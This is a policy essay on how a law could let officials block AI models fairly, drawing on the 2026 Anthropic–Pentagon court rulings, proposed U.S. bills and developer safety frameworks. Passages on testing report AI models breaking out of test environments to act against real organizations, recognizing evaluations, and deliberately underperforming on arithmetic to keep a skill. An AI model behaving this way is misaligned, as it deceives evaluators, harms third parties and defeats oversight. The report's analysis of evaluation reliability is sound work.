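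The Trump administration has kept pressing to end panel review of security claims. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) asks members to adopt an official interpretation of the security exceptions in all three WTO agreements. Under the wording quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a panel would only "note the invocation". Adopting the interpretation would require the votes of three-quarters of the members, who in practice prefer to decide by consensus. The proposal also competes with many others. South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) lists reform papers from the European Union, China, India and several groups of developing countries, including one from African, Caribbean and Pacific members that defends consensus.

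Rebalancing would be harder to arrange for an AI developer than for a country. A government hurt by a tariff can raise its own tariffs, and that threat gives the other side a reason to negotiate. Alder cannot retaliate against its own ministry, so a law would have to give it a right to compensation. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, and the minister who held the grudge would lose nothing unless the payment embarrassed the government.

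## How American courts test a stated reason, and the two Anthropic rulings

The steel importers lost partly because judges would not examine whether the president's stated reason was his real one, though American judges do so in other kinds of cases. In 2026, two courts examined the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a security risk and, within a month of each other, reached opposite conclusions about why officials had done it.

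### When judges look behind a stated reason

The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question for months before the Justice Department requested it, and that his staff had looked for another department willing to make the request. Five of the nine justices found his explanation contrived and sent the decision back to his department. The administration ran out of time to offer a better explanation, so it dropped the question.

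The ruling still allows officials to have unstated reasons alongside a stated one, and to take office already wanting a particular result. Ross lost because the Voting Rights Act seemed to have played almost no part in his decision. Under this rule, a court would likely reject a minister's decision to block Alder's model if the minister had invented the danger, but probably not if the model really was dangerous and the minister also disliked Alder.

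Judges ask much less when officials cite national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the challengers to Trump's ban on people from several mostly Muslim countries pointed out that he had called during his campaign for keeping all Muslims out. Five justices considered his statements and still upheld the ban, because security concerns unrelated to religion could reasonably explain it. The importers of Turkish steel lost under a similar test. But the travel ban concerned the entry of foreigners, where judges defer to the president more than almost anywhere else.

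A security claim can still fail for lack of evidence. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a Chinese military company, which would have stopped Americans from investing in it. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's spending on 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), a federal judge in Washington found this evidence too weak and suspended the listing, and the department stopped defending it two months later. Xiaomi did not have to prove that anyone was hostile to it. A developer with a similar case would do better to attack the evidence, since a missing test result is much easier to prove than a motive.

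Officials can also hurt a company through its business partners. The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop the group because of its gun advocacy. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go ahead and rejected the argument that pressure on business relationships has nothing to do with speech. A company willing to sue could use this ruling against informal requests meant to punish its speech.

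Vullo's case was one kind of First Amendment retaliation claim, in which someone accuses officials of punishing protected speech. Judge Rita Lin explains the test in her ruling for Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company must first show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response. The government must then prove that it *would* have done the same thing without the wish to retaliate, not just that it *could* have.

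This rule puts the burden of proof on the government in mixed-motive cases, where most other claims fail. In *Transpacific*, any conceivable good reason was enough to save the tariff on Turkey, but under the retaliation test, officials have to show that they would have done the same thing without the retaliatory motive.

Judge Lin discusses another 2026 case, in which federal unions challenged an executive order as retaliation. The unions pointed to hostile remarks in the talking points that accompanied the order. An appeals court ruled for the government because the order itself contained no such language, had a legitimate basis in security, and would have been issued anyway.

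### The contract and the ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defense users permitted offensive hacking operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the limits by technical means.

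In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

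The Pentagon's position was also reasonable. Existing law already limits what the military may do, and officials did not want a supplier to add limits of its own. Both sides could have ended the relationship there, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both sides also took their case to the press. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

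In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase the technology out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic online of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to defense.

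Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each relying on a different law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

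### Two laws and two courts

The first letter relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress passed this law after a 2010 Senate report warned that suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it.

Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which of those measures he considered. Under Pentagon regulations, the under secretary for intelligence must first assess the risk. The Secretary does not have to warn the company in advance.

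The second letter relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It requires the same two written findings but defines the danger more broadly. The danger can come from "any person", and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert". The head of an agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but can postpone both when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Only the D.C. Circuit can review the decision.

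Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Lin suspended both February directives and the § 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict.

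### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public.

Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Besides the two posts, she relied on Michael's memo, in which he attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo contained all of the government's reasoning, and Michael wrote it after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic before March 2, in a relationship of about two years.

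The government's main technical claim also failed. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17, but a week later, in another declaration, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not access a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. By summer it was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, but Judge Lin noted that many software suppliers could pose the same risk.

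Judge Lin also concluded that officials had not acted as if they genuinely feared that Anthropic would tamper with its software. Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers, and Michael was close to a deal with the company the day after Hegseth signed the determination. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

The government's best argument was that Anthropic had talked about AI safety for years, but the government acted only after the company refused the contract term. It said it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Judge Lin held that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without any security concern, and officials first threatened a designation after the dispute became public.

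This is the least secure part of her ruling. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum was about the contract and implied that Anthropic could avoid the penalty by signing. Judge Lin inferred that signing would not have helped, because a government lawyer argued that summer that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. But that argument is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. Anthropic also refused the term and criticized it publicly on the same day, so the timing can't show which one led to the designation.

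The scope of the penalties supports her finding more strongly. A customer who can't agree on terms can stop buying, but Trump and Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every agency, including ones with no security role, and from every military contractor's business. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to give contractors that order, but never withdrew it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

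Judge Lin also held that the designation violated § 3252. She read the law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had declared less intrusive measures unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to Congress discussed any. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, had written it.

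She also found a violation of due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. Officials showed no urgency that would excuse them from warning Anthropic first, and a warning would have let the company correct Michael's mistake about how the model worked. Anthropic knew the Pentagon objected to its contract terms, but it had no chance to answer the security accusation before the penalty.

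Judge Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started with a different question, whether the military could rely on Claude to follow instructions, and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's doubts.

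The majority drew part of its evidence from Anthropic, whose co-founder Jared Kaplan had explained that the company trains Claude to follow principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority pointed out that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. It also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform.

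That concern is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic wishing the military harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

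According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority fit this risk into the law by reading "manipulate" in its dictionary sense of skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, which requires no bad motive. Anthropic could therefore be a supply-chain risk because of "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

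The majority rejected the retaliation claim on the same reasoning. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The majority also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to object.

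Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, concluding from its wording and history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a certain danger as soon as it can and will enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. That reading would cover many ordinary software licenses.

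Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic, despite Michael's efforts to find some. But CCIA reports that her dissent dealt entirely with the definition. She therefore offered no competing account of the Pentagon's motive, so the two-to-one vote doesn't show that any judge on the panel accepted the retaliation claim.

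### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts under review | Both February 27 directives and the designation | The exclusion under § 4713 |
| Main security question | Could Anthropic sabotage the model? | Would Claude do what the military asked? |
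| Motive | To punish public criticism | To respond to a refused contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it in advance | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

The courts applied different statutes, which explains much of the split, and each could be right about the law it applied. Under one statute, it is hard to describe a supplier that openly refuses a term as an adversary planning to "subvert" a system. Under the other, it is easier, though still a stretch, to say that "any person" who builds limits into a product may "manipulate" how it works.

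The two courts disagreed about motive because they interpreted the same events differently. The statutes can't explain this disagreement, since the First Amendment applies equally to both cases. Judge Lin found that an Anthropic executive had only asked a contractor about the overseas operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority treated the episode as a real dispute that left commanders uncertain. Judge Lin also noted that the one refusal the government kept citing, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix it.

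The two courts also reviewed different acts. Judge Lin reviewed the social media posts as official orders, and she could compare their broad reach with the narrow risk in Michael's memo. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much closer to what a dissatisfied customer might do. This difference can partly reconcile the results. Hegseth might well have excluded a company that quietly refused his term, but he would probably not have forbidden every military contractor to do business with it.

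The two courts also differed in how much they deferred to the government. The D.C. Circuit majority said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". Judge Lin also accepted that officials deserve deference, but she required some articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model, and a loss of trust was not enough. The D.C. Circuit could accept the Pentagon's doubts more easily because it asked only whether Claude might refuse a task, and Anthropic agreed that Claude sometimes does.

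Judge Lin's ruling blocks the ban across federal agencies, the order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. But the § 4713 exclusion, which the government needed most, still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. By invoking both laws on the same day, officials ensured that Anthropic would have to win two challenges.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and argues that he skipped the advance notice Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

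The petition was still undecided in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Judge Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

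### Lessons for a gate law

Judge Lin's ruling shows how useful detailed procedures can be to a company even when officials ignore them. Section 3252 required a discussion of less intrusive measures, and Anthropic could prove from the government's own files that officials had omitted it. A gate law should require the same discussion before the ministry blocks Alder's model, and it should require officials to finish the risk assessment before anyone announces the result. It should also bar an official who is negotiating with a developer from assessing its model. Michael may have been sincere, but he assessed Anthropic while it was turning him down in negotiations.

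Her ruling offers less protection against careful officials. If Hegseth had said nothing online, waited six weeks and asked the under secretary for intelligence to write a longer memo, Anthropic would have lost much of its evidence. She contrasted the Pentagon's haste with a 2022 Supreme Court case. In that case, an agency spent about six weeks reconsidering a policy that officials already wanted to end, and the justices did not find that suspicious.

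Retaliation claims also protect only speech and similar rights. Suppose the minister blocks Alder because he or she is friends with Birch's founder, and Alder has never commented on the government. Alder could argue that the stated reason was a pretext, but the burden of proof would not shift to the ministry. A gate law could shift that burden whenever a developer produces solid evidence of unequal treatment, so that the ministry must prove it would have blocked any other developer's model on the same test results.

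The D.C. Circuit's ruling mainly shows the risk of open-ended wording. Congress ended a list of hostile acts with "otherwise manipulate", and two judges applied that phrase to an American company's openly stated contract terms. A gate law that ended its list of dangers with "or otherwise threaten national security" would invite a similarly broad reading. The law should expressly exclude refusing a government contract, or limiting how the government uses a model, from its definition of a dangerous capability. Otherwise, a ministry could treat a model's refusal to help with surveillance as a defect and bar everyone else from using the model.

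Drafters should be equally careful with exceptions for urgency. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic first and heard its objections later, yet it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the D.C. Circuit and still lost. A ministry that claims it has no time to warn a developer should have to stop using the model itself or explain why the urgent danger does not apply to its own staff.

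In the Pentagon dispute, the government was also choosing what to buy, and judges give it more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Judge Lin refused to apply that more lenient approach because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract. A ministry that blocks Alder's model from the whole market is acting as a regulator, so courts should examine its reasons more strictly than the D.C. Circuit examined the Pentagon's, although a judge who defers on anything labeled national security might not.

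## Writing the standard for blocking a model

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because Congress had ended a list of dangers with the words "otherwise manipulate". A gate law needs to define much more narrowly when officials can block a model. A rule for hacking might read: "The ministry may block a model that could help attackers shut down hospitals or power grids if it breaks into an average of more than five of the ten test networks over five runs of the published test, and if no model already available performs as well."

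Each part of that sentence limits a minister who dislikes Alder. Because it names a specific harm, the minister can't block a model for putting people out of work. Because it names a capability that testers can measure, Alder can hire someone to repeat the test. The last condition requires a finding of marginal risk, so the minister has to explain what Alder's model adds to what attackers can already get.

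The ministry also has to publish the limit before it knows any model's score. Suppose Alder's new model breaks into seven networks and Birch's into six. A minister who has seen both results can announce that anything above six is too dangerous, a rule that looks neutral but blocks only Alder's model.

### What the existing triggers cover

Executive Order 14409's classified threshold for hacking ability is an example of what to avoid. Under the Federal Register text, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on where it is set. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), complained of a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

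The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outsider to catch errors. Outsiders could not catch favoritism either, because only a few cleared officials would know if the director moved the threshold after seeing the score of a friend's model.

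The unpublished framework that followed in August is even vaguer. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. The state of the art also changes as new models are released, so a model could gain or lose the label without changing.

The FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage figures are much better. But testers measure capability rather than harm, so somebody has to infer from a test score whether a model could cause, say, 50 deaths, and an official can stretch that inference. The bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to publish test methods but doesn't require it. Nothing in its emergency section stops the Secretary from publishing new methods after seeing a model, and the Secretary only has to tell Congress about changes twice a year.

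The bill sets out more carefully which models it covers. Officials can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and a change takes effect at least 180 days after publication. That is a good rule for capability limits too, though computing power is a poor measure of danger. Representative Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act instead covers models based on what they can do. The blogger thezvi calls this approach "tricky but in theory great" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

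The FRONTIER Act also contains a risk-benefit test, which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The test guides the independent organizations that would assess the largest developers. The Secretary doesn't have to apply it before issuing an emergency order, and could therefore block a model that would prevent far more harm than it caused. Requiring the test for emergency orders would help prevent this, but it would also give a hostile official something new to manipulate. The benefits of an unreleased model are hard to measure, so the minister could easily decide that Alder's are small.

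The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system only after a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Establishing that such harm has happened is far easier than predicting it, but a government relying on this criterion could not act in time to prevent the harm.

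The other kinds of incident don't require any harm. They include a system hiding a capability or an action from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Capable AI agents do this fairly often. By August 2026, three major developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had disclosed that their models had broken into another company's systems during safety tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

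Lieu's bill exempts red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "other structured testing". But it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and officials could argue that a test was no longer controlled once the model reached the internet. A minister could then find a covered incident at almost any leading company and choose which one to punish. The bill also directs the department to redefine every year which companies and systems are covered, and lets it consider anything the Secretary "determines relevant".

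Developers have written some of the more precise thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each kind of danger. For hacking, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help. OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

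In 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in a new model. This is sensible caution in a company judging its own product, but it would be a bad legal standard. A ministry can rarely rule out a dangerous capability in a strong model, so it could block any strong model it chose. A gate law should require the ministry to find that a model has the capability before blocking it.

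Companies also rewrite their thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework in August, as its models approached the top level. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite in February 2026, and by July 8 the company was on version 3.4. Anthropic described its April changes as clarifications, including one to its definition of a model that speeds up AI research. A company can reasonably revise a voluntary policy this often, but a ministry with the same freedom could change its threshold whenever a particular model arrived.

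| Trigger | What sets it off | Can a developer know the limit in advance? | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A score above a classified hacking threshold | Probably not | None required |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The harm, but not the score | Only with sources other than AI models |
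| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident, which may have harmed nobody | Only for deaths and damage | None required |
| OpenAI's framework | A High or Critical capability | Yes, but OpenAI judges and can revise it | OpenAI may relax its rules if a rival releases a high-risk model |

A published limit will go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A 50% limit set in August would have been well exceeded by November. The ministry has to be able to change its limits, but each change should apply only to models submitted after a notice period. For capability limits, 180 days is probably too long, and 60 might be enough. The notice period should apply to looser limits as well as tighter ones, or the minister could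 relax a limit the week Birch needs it.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A finding of marginal risk depends on what the ministry compares the model with. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A weapon recipe that is already in a library therefore doesn't count against Alder's model, but one that is otherwise available only from Birch's model can, so the Secretary could block Alder for giving help that Birch's customers have had for months.

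It makes sense to write the law this way because, if rival models counted, the first company to release something dangerous would make it legal for everyone else to do the same. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a version of this problem, since it allows the company to adjust its requirements when a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The last condition in the sample trigger at the start of this section has the same flaw. Small improvements can also add up. If each release is only slightly better at hacking than the one before, none adds much marginal risk, but the total after ten releases could be enormous.

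How Birch's model should affect the ministry's decision to block Alder's depends on whether the ministry can restrict both. If Birch's model runs on Birch's servers, the ministry can restrict it as easily as Alder's. The ministry should then have to act against both models or explain why it treats them differently, but Alder should not gain a right to release.

If anyone can already download the comparison model, the standard should give full weight to marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds beyond that of the open models available on a fixed date. The ministry should update that date once a year.

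The White House framework left out open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes them as less advanced than the top American products. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said a voluntary American scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is a fair reason not to ask Chinese developers for early access, but officials deciding whether to hold back an American model still need to know what Kimi K3 can do.

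### A same-treatment rule

The Turkish steel case suggested a same-treatment rule, which would require the ministry to list comparable models in its order and justify not blocking them. The rule should define "comparable" by the danger the models pose, as the WTO's consistency test for food does. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement.

The ministry could justify blocking Alder's model but not Birch's if Birch's had better filters or were limited by agreement to hospitals and banks. Not having tested Birch's model yet should be an acceptable reason only for a short time, because otherwise officials could avoid the rule by never testing models from companies they favor. After 30 days, say, the ministry would have to test Birch's model or lift the order against Alder, unless it showed that the delay was unavoidable.

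Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that whether the Commerce Department's June letter singled out Anthropic was "a big question" until OpenAI's delay two weeks later suggested an answer. A same-treatment rule would have required the department to address OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in that letter.

Statistics alone can't show that a block is pretextual. Suppose five companies have comparable models and the ministry blocks one, Alder's. An honest ministry choosing at random would block Alder a fifth of the time, so one order proves very little. If a judge initially saw a 10% chance that the minister was targeting Alder, and assumed that such a minister would certainly choose Alder, the order should raise that estimate to only about 36%.

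More orders help quickly. Suppose the five companies have 20 comparable models on sale, four each. The chance that two random orders both hit Alder is about 1 in 32, and for three it is 1 in 285. For four it is 1 in 4,845, because there are 4,845 ways to pick four models out of 20 and only one of them consists of Alder's four. (If nobody had identified Alder as the likely target beforehand, the right figure is the chance that all four orders hit the same company, whichever it was, which is 1 in 969.)

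But by the fourth order, Alder has nothing left to sell. The calculation also assumes that the 20 models are comparable, which the ministry would deny. Alder's four models probably share the same filters, so an honest ministry that found the filters weak would block all four. A judge can reject that explanation only by looking at the filters. A list of comparable models, with reasons, gives the judge something to check after the first order.

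### How far to trust the tests

A same-treatment rule works only if the scores are reliable, and capability tests are noisy. A model with an even chance of breaking into each of ten networks, independently, will exceed the limit of five in about 38% of single runs. If the ministry runs the test three times, the model will exceed the limit 76% of the time if the highest score is kept and 5% of the time if the lowest is kept. A minister could therefore block Alder and clear an equally capable model from Birch without falsifying anything. The law should fix the number of runs in advance and require the ministry to count all of them.

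Testers also disagree about how hard to push a model. Giving it better tools or more time, or switching off its safeguards, raises its score. Testers can also lose control of the test conditions. In July, hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute led to 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the researchers still don't fully understand why the models left the intended test environment.

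Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. This ability matters if the model then behaves differently. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. Those setups were artificial and the models are now old, but a gate creates a similar incentive by penalizing a high score.

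These problems make high scores much more trustworthy than low ones. If a model breaks into seven networks under fair conditions, it can break into networks, even if it suspected it was being tested. If it breaks into none, it may be harmless, or it may have held back. A blocking order based on a demonstrated success is therefore fairly solid. The danger is that officials will explain away low scores selectively. A minister could say that Alder's model recognized the test and that its score of two proves nothing, while accepting the same score from Birch, even though both models may well have recognized the test. The ministry should have to check every model for test recognition in the same way and apply the same consequence.

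### Publishing the test without giving away the answers

Publishing the full test would let critics examine it, but it could also help developers evade it. Under a gate, a developer wants a low score. A developer that knew the ten networks could train its model to fail on exactly those while leaving its hacking skill intact. An attacker might also learn from a published biology test which steps matter.

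Neither problem requires the ministry to hide the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the American classified benchmark with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the developer argue otherwise. A ministry could publish the harm, the limit, the scoring method, the number of runs and a few sample networks, and keep the real networks secret. It could replace some networks each year and publish the old ones, so that outsiders could check whether past scores were fair. It would have to test all the models it compares on the same networks.

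Some secrecy would remain, and a minister could still choose secret networks that suit Alder's model. For tests involving biological weapons, even old questions may be too dangerous to release. In those cases, the developer's experts with security clearances should at least see the questions after the test.

### Keeping political content out

A trigger can be measurable, public and fixed in advance and still be used for censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical document of February 2024 turned this into a test. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it is supposed to refuse. This test is more precise than anything in the American bills, and its precision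 makes the censorship more effective.

American officials have also shown some interest in models' politics. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", though the order doesn't cover what companies can release. He attacked Anthropic as "woke" in the post where he told agencies to stop using its products.

The three routes to catastrophe in the FRONTIER Act leave little room for blocking a model over its opinions, since opinions are not a weapon, a crime or an escape. But an official could cite them as evidence, for example by treating a model's criticism of the president as a sign that it is out of control. A gate law should therefore prohibit findings based on the opinions a model expresses or declines to express, or on the public figures and policies it favors.

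Persuasion is the hard case. A model that could talk millions of people into anything might be dangerous, and testers could measure this ability neutrally by seeing how far it shifts opinions on randomly chosen topics. But a minister would still have to decide which persuasion counted as harmful, and could easily choose persuasion that cost the government votes. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. A gate law should leave it out too, even though that creates a gap. The legislature can add it later if the evidence of mass manipulation becomes strong.

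## Who tests the model and who decides

A published limit on test scores protects Alder only if the people running the test want an accurate result. In a gate, somebody measures the model, somebody decides whether to restrict it, and somebody reviews that decision if the developer objects. When one department does all three, a minister with a grudge can restrict the model without help from anyone outside the department.

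Suppose Alder's new model breaks into four of the ten test networks, which is under the limit of five. The minister asks the chief tester to test it again. The tester, whose budget the minister controls, gives the model better tools, and it breaks into six. The minister signs an order citing that score. Alder appeals to a hearing officer who also works for the minister and has only the ministry's results as evidence. The minister can do all this without anyone forging a result. If a separate body ran the test, the minister would have to pressure people outside the ministry, who could complain in public.

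American law separates these jobs only partly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an official who investigates or prosecutes a case in a formal hearing may not help decide it. But Congress exempted agency heads and decisions on initial licenses, and approving a new model would be roughly an initial licensing decision. The Constitution doesn't generally require the separation either. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let one medical board both investigate a doctor and rule on his license. Congress would have to write the separation into the gate law.

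The Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the export-control bureau, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the June 2026 letter against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would also give the department the emergency power and the first hearing. In June, though, officials seem to have bypassed the testers rather than pressured them. Sexton writes that Amazon's warning went to officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

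### The Plan B case

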